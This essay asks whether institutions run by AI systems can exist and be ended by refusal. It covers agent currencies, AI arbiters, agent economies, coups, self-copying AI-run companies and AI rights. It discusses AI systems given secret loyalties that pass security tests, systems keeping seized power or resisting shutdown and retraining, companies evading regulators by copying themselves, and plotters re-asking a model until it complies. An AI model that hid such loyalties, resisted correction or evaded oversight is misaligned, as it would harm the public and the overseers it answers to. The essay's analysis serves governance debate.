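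Suppose a hardware fault changes the recorded debt from 30,000 euros to 300,000. When people were still around, Owen could have shown that the new figure was wrong, much as the earlier owners in East Germany disputed the altered land registers. The software can still compare the entry with a backup and restore the old figure. But if the fault had reached the backup first, the same procedure might have replaced the right figure with the wrong one, and nobody would have lost any money. With no one left to owe or be owed, it is hard to see what would make either figure correct, which counts against treating the record as the debt itself.

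### A currency that people refuse

Now suppose people are still here, and Crumb, the AI-run company that sells Ruth's bread to cafés, has been using a digital token. After a fraud, people reject the token. Shops refuse it, banks won't exchange it, and courts won't enforce debts in it. But Crumb's manager can still use it to buy delivery plans from an AI-run logistics firm, which spends it on weather forecasts from a third AI-run company.

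Searle thought computers could not accept anything, so on his theory the token stopped being money when people stopped accepting it. But Crumb and its partners may have human owners. If the owners know about the tokens and let their companies keep them, they are going along with the currency, which Searle usually counts as acceptance. On his theory, the token has clearly stopped being money only if the owners don't know about it, or if the companies have no owners, like Bayern's. A follower of Brandom could say that the token is still money for the AI systems, provided they can hold one another to account for it.

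The theory of records does not help much here. The ledger shows who holds which tokens both before and after people refuse them, but not whether anyone will give anything in exchange for them.

On the incentive theory, survival depends on numbers. The Swiss dinar kept circulating after Baghdad disowned it because enough people went on taking it, and a token might do the same among AI systems. A small model illustrates the point. Suppose that accepting a token costs a trader 3, for the checks and software it needs. The trader gains 10 if its next partner takes the token and nothing otherwise. It accepts the token if

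share of partners who accept × gain from trade ≥ cost of accepting.

With these numbers, at least 30 per cent of partners must accept the token for the average gain from accepting it to cover the cost, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. This condition holds easily while people use the token, because nearly everyone accepts it. Once people stop, only the AI systems still accept it. If they make up 20 per cent of partners, the average gain is 2, which is less than the cost of 3, so they stop too and the token goes out of use. If they make up 40 per cent, the average gain is 4, so they keep accepting the token and it stays in use.

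This assumes that AI systems can make full use of what they buy from one another. But they run on electricity and hardware. If people sell both and want ordinary money for them, a delivery plan is worth less to a company that may be unable to keep its computers running. If this reduces the gain from trade to 5, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 5 = 3.

| AI systems' share of partners | Gain from trade | Average gain from accepting | Cost | The token, once people refuse it |
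|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 | Dies |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 3 | Survives |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 | Dies |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 3 | Just survives |
| 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | Survives |

The share that matters is the share among a trader's own partners, which may be very different from the share among all traders. AI-run companies could be one in ten of the country's companies and still make up 70 per cent of those Crumb deals with. So a token has a better chance if AI systems trade mainly with one another.

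Institutions might come to operate among AI systems alone without any boycott. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy of people and AI agents in which two agents buy from each other only if each can at least double its marginal utility (roughly, the benefit from a little more spending). In some equilibria with three or more agents, the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones. The outcome depends on who buys from whom as well as on how productive each agent is. Because the model holds the amount of currency fixed and has every agent act on its own, it shows that such a split is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

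Economists have built much fuller models of why people accept money. *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, 2000) sets out a model in which traders meet at random and each produces one kind of good but wants other kinds. A trader who gives up goods for money must guess how many others will take the money later. If the money has no use of its own, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts it. So even at 40 per cent, Crumb and its partners would abandon the token if each expected the others to. Companies that all ran on the same AI model might change their expectations together, perhaps after a single update.

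In the basic version of that model, the threshold also depends on how easily traders can barter. Money has to be at least as easy to pass on as goods are to swap, so the threshold never falls below the chance that someone who has what a trader wants also wants what the trader makes. AI systems might be very good at finding such matches, in which case they would have less need for any currency, including one of their own.

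A currency is more secure if its tokens are useful in themselves. Suppose each token gives its holder a daily allowance of computing time. If the allowance is large enough, it is worth accepting tokens even when nobody else does, so the equilibrium in which everyone refuses them disappears. But if the allowance is too large, holders keep their tokens and the currency stops circulating.

Real traders also differ from one another, as people and AI systems would. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (2018) finds that an economy moving toward full acceptance of a currency can pass through a phase in which only some traders prefer the currency to goods. A currency that only AI-run companies use might therefore be one that is starting to spread, as easily as one that people have stopped using.

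There is a little experimental evidence on what happens when a token stops being useful. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put language-model agents in worlds of six for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little each time it used its model, and dropped out for good at zero. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity problems, but only three were available each day. They could also give energy to one another, although nobody told them to trade, lend or help.

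In the twelve main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not have covered the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running afterwards. In four other worlds, the researchers kept the energy accounts but let agents keep running with no energy. Agents made one transfer in these worlds, against 41 in four matched worlds where energy still mattered. Nearly all of the drop came from two worlds with GPT agents, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers even when energy mattered. This evidence is thin, but it fits the model, because agents could still send the same units in the same way and almost stopped doing so once the units no longer kept an agent running.

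### An office that no person has heard of

Suppose the agents working for the mill, the flour merchant and Crumb have repeated disputes over damp flour. They start referring these disputes to one agent, which they call the arbiter, and pay whatever refunds it orders. When its operator replaces it, a new agent takes over the unfinished cases. No person has read any of the agents' messages, and no law or contract mentions an arbiter.

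For Searle there would be no such office, only machines behaving as if there were one. But an accountant who later wanted to know why the mill had refunded Crumb would find it hard to explain without mentioning the arbiter. Searle could reply that a description can be useful without being literally true, as when we say a thermostat wants the room warmer. But if he was wrong and computers do have minds, his own theory would allow the office to exist.

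Guala and Hindriks have a weaker requirement, on which the office of arbiter exists if the agents can represent the rule in symbols and each does better by following the arbiter's rulings while the others do. Ferraris could perhaps count the rulings as recorded acts between machines that act for companies. But nobody at those companies authorised the agents to set up a court, so it is doubtful that the agents were acting for anyone when they did.

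Giving an agent a title is not enough to create an institution. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, in which an agent crowns itself "KingMolt" and tells other agents to subscribe to its page and pledge their loyalty or "be swept into irrelevance". The post has the form of one of Searle's declarations, but an agent becomes king only if others accept it as king, and nothing on the forum obliged any agent to obey.

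Zhang and Shang compared leaders who had real power with leaders who had only the title. In all twelve main worlds, the agents campaigned and voted for a leader. In six, the winner decided who got the day's problems. In the other six, the software assigned the problems at random and the winner was a figurehead. In the worlds with real leaders, agents made ten specific promises of work, and in three cases an agent voted for a candidate in return for work and then received it. One candidate offered another agent a place in return for its support, won, and gave the work to others. It later told the agent, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Agents made no such promises or exchanges in the worlds with figureheads.

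Real power also made the worlds less equal. The researchers averaged two measures of inequality, in access to work and in energy, where 0 means that all agents have the same. The average was 0.085 higher under real leaders, who gave themselves more of the work. But under real leaders, fewer problems went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. Agents still competed for the post when the researchers replaced words such as "leader" with neutral symbols, which suggests that they were responding to what the winner could do and not just acting out an election.

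The leader had power because the experimenters' software carried out its decisions whether or not the other agents respected them. In that sense, people had recognised the office before any agent held it. The agent that handed out work on OpenAI's message board is more like the arbiter, because no software made anyone take its assignments. An office like that has power only to the extent that other agents comply. If the mill ignored a ruling, the arbiter could do nothing unless the other agents then refused to deal with the mill.

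### For whom is it an office?

The theories are easier to reconcile if we ask *for whom* the arbiter holds an office. Searle's formula allows for this with its "context C", but Smith thought the formula failed in some cases. In Smith and Searle, he describes an area on the border between India and China that counts as Indian for one side and as Chinese for the other, and neither view takes priority. He suggests that both sides could be wrong. Searle answers that the two countries are competing for the right to assign a status, and that judges, and in the end perhaps armies, have the job of settling who wins. His theory is meant only to describe what they are competing for.

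Searle is right that a theory of institutions does not have to draw the border. But his answer seems to accept that a status can hold for one group and not another, and that nothing above the two groups has to decide between them. For example, a herder in the disputed area has to worry about both countries' patrols.

Sometimes one group's view does take priority. Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. People there accept them as dollars, but an American bank would reject them, and the bank would be right because the notes are supposed to be American money. If Crumb's token were supposed to be a euro, the European Central Bank could settle the matter in the same way. But if it is only supposed to be a token that some companies accept, people who refuse it have not shown that those companies are mistaken.

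A whole state can be in this position. Somaliland declared its independence from Somalia in 1991. It has its own police, courts, currency and guarded borders, but for decades no other country formally recognised it, and few do now. Inside Somaliland, people can be expected to obey a court order to pay a debt. Most foreign governments treat the territory as part of Somalia, which makes it much harder for Somaliland to borrow abroad or sign treaties. It would be odd to deny that its courts exist or to claim that their orders bind someone in Lisbon.

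The arbiter's orders have the same limit. Suppose it rules that Ruth must pay a fine for returning Crumb's van a day late. The agents that accept the arbiter may treat this as settled. But Ruth never accepted the arbiter, and neither did her courts or anyone who made her laws, so on Searle's theory the ruling gives her no reason to pay. If Northgate Bread had signed a contract that sent its disputes to the arbiter, a court might enforce the ruling, but Ruth's duty to pay would then come from contract law, which people accept.

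One objection is that outsiders sometimes have to respect institutions they don't share. British settlers in Australia treated the land as if nobody owned it, although Aboriginal people had their own rules about who belonged where. The High Court of Australia rejected that assumption in the 1992 *Mabo* case, and few people today would defend the settlers by pointing out that they had never accepted those rules. The objection is a good one, but it relies on the harm done to the people whose institutions the settlers ignored. If AI systems can be wronged, Ruth might owe some respect to arrangements that matter to them. If they can't, she may still have to leave Crumb's property alone, but only because she would otherwise be wronging its owners.

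The AI systems might make Ruth pay anyway. If AI-run companies owned every mill in the region, they could refuse her flour until she paid the fine. The arbiter would then have power over her because she needs flour, and authority over the AI systems because they treat its rulings as settling what they should do. Searle distinguished power from authority in the same way when discussing an occupying army.

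The distinction between power and authority is hard to maintain over time. Ruth might pay the first fine angrily, the tenth with indifference and the fiftieth by standing order. If going along grudgingly is enough for acceptance, as Searle usually held, she has by then accepted the arbiter, and its power over her has become authority. If acceptance requires her to believe she owes the fines, its power has not become authority. Under the broader definition, control of the flour supply rather easily becomes a right to give orders, which is a reason to use the narrower one when asking what people owe to an institution run by AI systems.

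### Economies built for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed economies in which AI agents would trade largely with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets for AI agents. They ask how permeable it should be, meaning how easily events inside it could affect the human economy and vice versa.

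Agents might have a currency of their own. For example, if two people's AI assistants both want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, one could give way in return for a payment in agent currency, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. Trading programs probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. If AI agents set off a similar crash, a separate currency might also keep some of the damage from spreading.

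If the separation were complete, however, the assistants could not book a real room, because hotels want ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", and suggest that people oversee the exchange between agent currency and ordinary money. They also doubt that any one body could decide how permeable the economy is, because that depends on the choices of everyone who trades across the boundary. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident if nobody acts.

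The systems AI agents use today are even closer to human money. According to Ruan, the companies behind x402, a system for small payments between agents, include Visa, Stripe, Google and Amazon's cloud business. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* also reproduces a Moltbook post in which an agent announced what it called the first complete legal system for AI agents. In this system, a program holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, and arbitrators who have put up a deposit decide any dispute. But the payments are in USDC, a token that an American company, Circle, promises to exchange for dollars. If people would no longer give dollars for USDC, the payments the arbitrators award would be worth little.

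Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes cutting more of these ties. At present, Xu says, everything an agent does ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Instead, an agent would create its own keys, without anyone's permission, and build up a public record of its performance. When it hired another agent, it would pay into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money once it receives proof that the work is done. The program would enforce the agreement in place of a court, since suing or shaming an agent would be useless. An agent could also borrow against its reputation, which it would lose if it failed to repay.

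Automated enforcement works best where a computer can check the result, such as a calculation. A program cannot detect that a delivery of flour is damp unless a trusted person or system reports it. Losing a reputation is a penalty only if other agents then refuse to deal with the offender, so they would still have to recognise the offender's record as a reason to refuse.

People also decide which blockchain counts. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained millions of units of Ethereum's currency. The fund's code allowed this, but most users still switched to a new version of the ledger that let investors get their money back, while a minority kept the old one. Each version still has its own currency. Neither group could settle the dispute by pointing to the record, because they disagreed about which record to use.

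*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes nearly the opposite of Xu's independent agents. Every agent would be tied to an identified legal person, and anyone dealing with the agent could check that this person existed without learning who it was. Other software could confirm the agent's authority as it acted, so human law could keep up with trades too fast for people to follow. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could withdraw an agent's credentials, or even make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. They also raise the possibility of starting every user with the same amount of agent currency. To stop one person from collecting many shares, the system would have to check that each claim came from a different person.

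Arbel and colleagues stress that every AI system needs energy and hardware, so dependence on humans for these is the hardest to end. Xu proposes a market in which owners of computer chips rent them out, agents bid for them, and smart meters charge the agents for electricity. Agents would pay from their own earnings, in "closed loops" that need no human banker.

A trading loop without a banker can still include people. Somebody owns the chips and the power station, and accepts the agents' currency because it can buy groceries or pay wages. In the token model, that owner is one of the partners whose refusal could make the currency collapse. The loop could run without people only if AI-run companies also generated the power and made, housed and repaired the machines. The gain from trading among themselves could then return to 10 and the threshold to 30 per cent. By then, people might be buying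 their electricity from those companies, and a household that refused the token would have to find another source.

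## Can people still end an AI-run institution by refusing to recognise it?

Ten years after his coup, the general who rules Ruth's country has replaced most of his tax inspectors with software. AI-run companies pay most of his levy, and drones watch the main square. When he first took power, companies, judges and soldiers could have brought him down if enough of them had refused together to cooperate. Most people still detest him, but it is no longer clear how much their refusal would weaken him.

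### What institutions needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and markets have served people fairly well because these institutions could not run without people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. They also steer them by being necessary, since a state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate the workers and keep the soldiers content. If AI systems can do the work instead, that reason weakens, and strikes and votes lose some of their force. This gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

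Kulveit and colleagues' first premise, that institutions treat people well because they need them, has some historical support. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more inclusive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. But being needed did not protect enslaved people. Plantation owners depended entirely on their labour and used violence to stop them withholding it. The state needs little work from pensioners, yet they do quite well in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers honour the result. That seems right, and it suggests that who holds those few jobs matters more than how many people work.

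The second premise is that AI systems can supply what people supply. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at about 60 per cent and consumer spending at about 70 per cent, so people provide most of both supply and demand. They expect firms that keep people in charge to lose out to firms that don't, because AI systems work without rest and a firm can copy a good one instantly. AI systems can already do much of Owen's job, but they are much further from replacing a prison guard or someone who repairs power lines.

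If both premises hold, the institution loses less when people refuse to recognise it. Suppose the levy brings in 100 million euros a year, 80 million of it from companies that people run. If half of those companies refuse to pay, the general loses 40 million. If AI-run companies come to pay 80 million and human-run companies only 20 million, he loses 10 million when half of the human-run companies refuse. He would lose more if the AI-run companies' owners also refused, so the conclusion depends on whether those owners can still tell their companies what to do.

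Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in their account makes things worse, but real societies also push back. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money and bring it down. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. People have already pushed back on a small scale. In 2023, when studios still needed scripts, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI.

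Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist. They argued that companies profiting from AI would spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion. Neither side can show whether the resistance or the influence would be stronger, but timing clearly matters, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. In a simplified model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues use as one illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. People would therefore have the most power to refuse while their wages were rising and they had the least reason to.

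### A coup with fewer helpers

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways people might use the same technology to seize power deliberately. A head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In each case, a coup would need the cooperation of far fewer people than it does now.

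The argument is sound if AI systems can do those jobs, and Arendt had already made the essential point about robot soldiers. For now, the general could automate much more of his tax office than of his infantry. He would also exchange one kind of dependence for another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) starts from the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear their armies. AI makes the state more capable, but the ruler comes to depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. La Boétie's tyrant relied on thousands of people with something to lose, whereas the general might rely on one software supplier, which is easier to watch than an army but much harder to replace quickly.

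A contributor to *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report, adds that anyone who staged such a coup would have to trust the AI systems to hand over the power they had seized. The plotters could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, since the point of the plan was to do without people. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it offers everyone else little reassurance, because the AI systems would keep the power if a plotter was wrong to trust them.

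Coups also depend heavily on appearances. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's point that military units decide whether to comply partly by looking for signs of who is in control and who else will join. This is why plotters used to seize radio stations. An AI system that could convincingly forge orders and broadcasts might help a coup succeed without replacing any soldiers.

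### Four ways that refusal can fail

Refusing to recognise an AI-run institution can fail to end it because refusal no longer harms the institution, because people would lose too much by refusing, because they can't see what they are accepting, or because AI systems have shaped what they accept. There is some evidence for each reason, though most of it comes from institutions that people ran.

A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly taxes its citizens, is the nearest thing to an institution that refusal does not hurt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and neglect everyone else. Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic (*Do Natural Resources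 Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011). Michael Ross has argued that the tendency appears only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Even if Ross is right, oil states can do without their people's taxes but still employ human police and clerks, so they don't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's obedience either.

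People may also depend too much on an institution to refuse to recognise it. In 1894 the Pullman company, which built railway carriages near Chicago, cut its workers' wages but not the rents it charged them for company houses. The workers went on strike anyway, and railway workers across much of the country joined them, until federal troops helped to break the strike. So people who depend on an institution can sometimes still refuse it, but they risk more by doing so. If AI takes over most paid work, governments might tax the profits and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this well-meant remedy could make everyone dependent in the same way. The general could then stop the payments of anyone who joined a march. No country yet supports most of its adults out of AI profits, so nobody knows whether such payments would make people timid, or whether people would come to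 see them as a right and defend them as fiercely as they defend pensions.

There is better evidence that people go along with processes they can't inspect. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government used an automated calculation to reclaim welfare payments. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for only part of it could seem to have claimed too much, and then had to prove otherwise. Many people paid debts they did not owe, because they accepted that the state may collect debts and had no easy way to tell that these were not real. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund about 720 million Australian dollars. Refusal worked in the end, but it took about four years and needed lawyers and judges, even though the calculation was simple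 enough to explain in one sentence.

An AI system's reasons would be harder to check, and people may not know they are dealing with one. *Law at the Speed of AI* also claims that most organisations now have AI agents working without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. It presents this as a general understanding and cites no survey. If this is right, Owen could already be relying on agents he never agreed to use.

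Finally, AI systems may influence whether people want to refuse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But the experiments measured opinions, and a person can change their opinion about a policy without becoming more willing to obey a dictator.

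A ruler may not need to change anyone's mind, though. If Kuran is right that people stay quiet because they expect others to, controlling that expectation is enough. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. AI systems could censor posts more cheaply, and could also fill a forum with fake citizens who seem content. On Searle's theory, an institution that manufactured its own acceptance this way would be secure. That doesn't refute the theory, which is about how institutions exist. But in such a country, people's acceptance of the general would no longer show that he had to pay any attention to them.

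### Companies that copy themselves

A company's power looks much easier to end than a general's, because the state creates the company and can dissolve it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that the law has already solved the problem of switching off an AI-run company. The state only recognises natural persons, such as human beings, but it creates corporate persons and can end them through the proper legal procedure. This power is in effect an off-switch, "one which is already in place".

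Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre think AI-run companies could avoid being shut down. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports their argument about "machine corporations", or M-corps, which are run by software and have no person who can go to prison for what they do. They imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits decentralised autonomous organisations, and doing business in America or Europe. When a regulator acts against one, the group immediately challenges the action in court, transfers whatever assets it can to sister companies, and founds new companies to hold them.

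LoPucki had made a similar point about algorithmic entities. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes LoPucki as saying that founding a company takes as little as an hour and costs as little as seventy dollars in some places, and that if copies of an entity exist in three jurisdictions, an order against one has no effect on another. If a regulator needed six months to dissolve a company, a group that founded one every hour could found more than 4,000 more in that time, for about $300,000.

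Hoel and Aguirre also argue that fines would deter an M-corp less than they deter a company run by people. Suppose a fraud would earn a million euros but carry a 10 per cent chance of a fine of five million. The expected fine is 500,000 euros, so a company that cared only about money would commit the fraud. A human manager would also have to consider a 10 per cent chance of prison. Proving what an M-corp intended might mean searching millions or even billions of documents recording its reasoning, some perhaps in a form that people can't read.

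The historian Yuval Noah Harari has expressed almost the opposite fear. According to The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, he thinks an AI chief executive would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be its death. An AI manager that cared that much about its own company would be dangerous when the company was at risk, but the threat of dissolution would at least influence it. One that cared only about goals its copies shared could let the company dissolve. The Irish Times' columnist replies that ordinary companies already pursue profit whatever harm it does. That is fair, but their directors, unlike an AI manager, cannot copy themselves into a new company overnight.

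But copying an M-corp's software does not by itself create another company, because each new M-corp needs a registrar to enter it, a bank to open its account and courts to treat it as separate from the others. In Epstein's terms, a regulator that dissolves M-corps one at a time removes the grounds for each, and the group can supply new grounds faster than the regulator can remove them. A country that stops recognising companies that have no responsible human removes an anchor, so every copy loses its status there at once. The software would still exist, and might still hold money abroad or in a digital currency, but it could no longer sue, borrow or rely on limited liability in that country.

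Hoel and Aguirre want a country to charter a company, or let it do business there, only if an identifiable person has "real control" over it and answers for its conduct. They would also create a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and use international rules against money laundering to cut M-corps off from banks. Existing proposals for AI-run companies require less human control. Delaware's draft lets a company fill the role of member, and the human representative that Stanciuc describes in Argentina's bill signs papers but need not control anything.

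"Real control" would be hard to enforce. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts", but here a person would be the front for software. A court could ask whether the person knew what the company was doing and had ever overruled its AI manager, though a careful group would arrange for the person to overrule it a few times. Fewer people would agree to pose if they could go to prison for it.

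Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one country may go in restricting companies founded in another. California has avoided part of this problem with a law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own. The law helps victims who can find one of these parties, but not those harmed by a company whose developer and owners are out of reach.

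### Giving AI systems something to lose

Hoel and Aguirre would give AI systems a place in company law only alongside a person. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if highly capable AI systems had some rights. They consider an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has a reason to resist, which gives people a further reason to act first. Each side's best strategy is to disable the other permanently, even though both would prefer peace.

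Threatening the AI system with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to believe, since people might break it as soon as the system became more capable. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights that companies already have, to own property, make contracts and sue for injury. Trade gives both sides something that fighting would destroy. Some invented payoffs, with people's first, show how this works:

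| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 without trade; 8, 8 with trade | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. With trade, keeping the peace is the best response to peace, because it yields 8 instead of 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace also requires each side to expect the other to keep it. Courts that reliably enforce small contracts could help build that expectation over many years.

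When an AI system legally owns property, people have some leverage over it because they can refuse to recognise that property. A system with a bank account and a hundred open contracts has a good deal to lose, provided it wants what the money buys. But people could use this leverage only sparingly. If they cancelled AI systems' property whenever they felt uneasy, the systems would have no reason to trust the courts, and the gains from trade would disappear.

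Salib and Goldstein do not regard these rights as a complete solution. People can trade only if they have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein argue that people could meet this condition for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems were better than people at every job, they might leave some jobs to people so they could spend their own time on more valuable ones. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good reason to expect some trade, but it does not guarantee that the trade would pay enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. If food then cost more than a job paid, even people with jobs could starve.

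Stronger rights would protect an AI system from non-recognition altogether. Alexander and Simon argue that if some future system qualified as a natural person, a state could refuse it papers but could not end its personhood, just as refusing someone a birth certificate does not make that person a thing. They don't think today's systems qualify. Even for a system that did, they think an off-switch could be allowed, because governments already quarantine people and detain suspects before trial, and suspending an AI system while storing its state would be a similar, reversible restriction. Their argument shows that a country could keep the power to switch off a machine after losing the power to end an institution by refusing to recognise it.

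### If the clerks and soldiers are software

AI systems that do the work of clerks and soldiers might also be able to refuse orders as those people can. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The company observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. It asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Sharp's theory of power also rests on the observation that power depends on the cooperation of people such as soldiers and clerks.

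Claude then has to judge what is legitimate. The constitution suggests asking whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly or relying on concealment. The general fails the first test on the day of his coup. Ten years later the answer is less obvious, because his judges have long applied his decrees, and on Hart's account those decrees are law. It is unclear whether an AI clerk at the registry should refuse to file Northgate Bread's papers under them, because refusing would hurt Ruth more than the general.

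*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now decay more often because elected leaders gradually expand their own powers than because of coups. Each step may be lawful, and an AI system may handle only a small part of one step. A soldier in the square can see whom he is about to shoot, but a program that matches names to addresses may have no data showing whether the list is for jury service or for arrests.

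In doubtful cases, Claude's judgement will largely reflect its training, and therefore Anthropic's choices. Belshaw objects that Anthropic chose the values and the experts it consulted, and that the people affected had no power over the decision, even though the company is helping to build an AI assistant for British government services. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since circumstances will change quickly and this version will need correcting. That is sensible for a young document, but while the constitution remains easy to amend, the promise to refuse Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps it in the text and the training.

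The constitution also limits how Claude may refuse. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down or retrained, even if it concludes that the people in charge have gone badly wrong. This limit is justified because an AI system that fought its developers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be dangerous if it was mistaken. But it leaves Claude in a position rather like that of Major General Xu, whose troops went into Beijing without him. A model may be easier to replace than a general, because the change may only require new settings, not another officer willing to take command.

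Copies of a model share their training, so they are also more likely than people to refuse or comply together. Suppose a hundred clerks decide independently whether to process an unlawful order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses, and perhaps alerts others, is over 99 per cent. If a hundred copies of one model always decide alike, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is only 5 per cent. But if the model does refuse, all the copies refuse. Unlike Xu and his fellow commanders, none of them has to guess what the others will do. Anthropic tells Claude that its responses are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people may send it the same message.

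In practice, copies of a model do not decide exactly alike, because wording and chance affect what they do. If a model agreed to a plotter's request only once in a hundred tries, three hundred tries would give the plotter about a 95 per cent chance of success. A colonel who has heard a treasonous proposal remembers it and may report it, but a fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier attempts, so the plotter can rephrase the request and ask again unless somebody is monitoring.

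Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as though it were the last line of defence against misuse, because the company and its business customers have their own safeguards. That makes sense for a question about household chemicals. But if AI systems had replaced the clerks, or if the company itself were seizing power, there might be no other safeguard. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution sets out, and that some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. The general could also buy from a developer whose models had no such rule, or train a model to be loyal to him.

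Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how the systems are combined. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares using several suppliers to the old practice of dividing an army into rival forces, and argues that it works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. If the general can send his levy through any of three suppliers' systems, he needs only one to comply, whereas a single refusal stops the levy if all three must approve every payment.

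But a single refusal would also stop a lawful tax, and three companies would then hold a veto that voters never gave them. Ruth's country could let a court overrule them, and then the general would need the judges on his side, as he did before there was any software.
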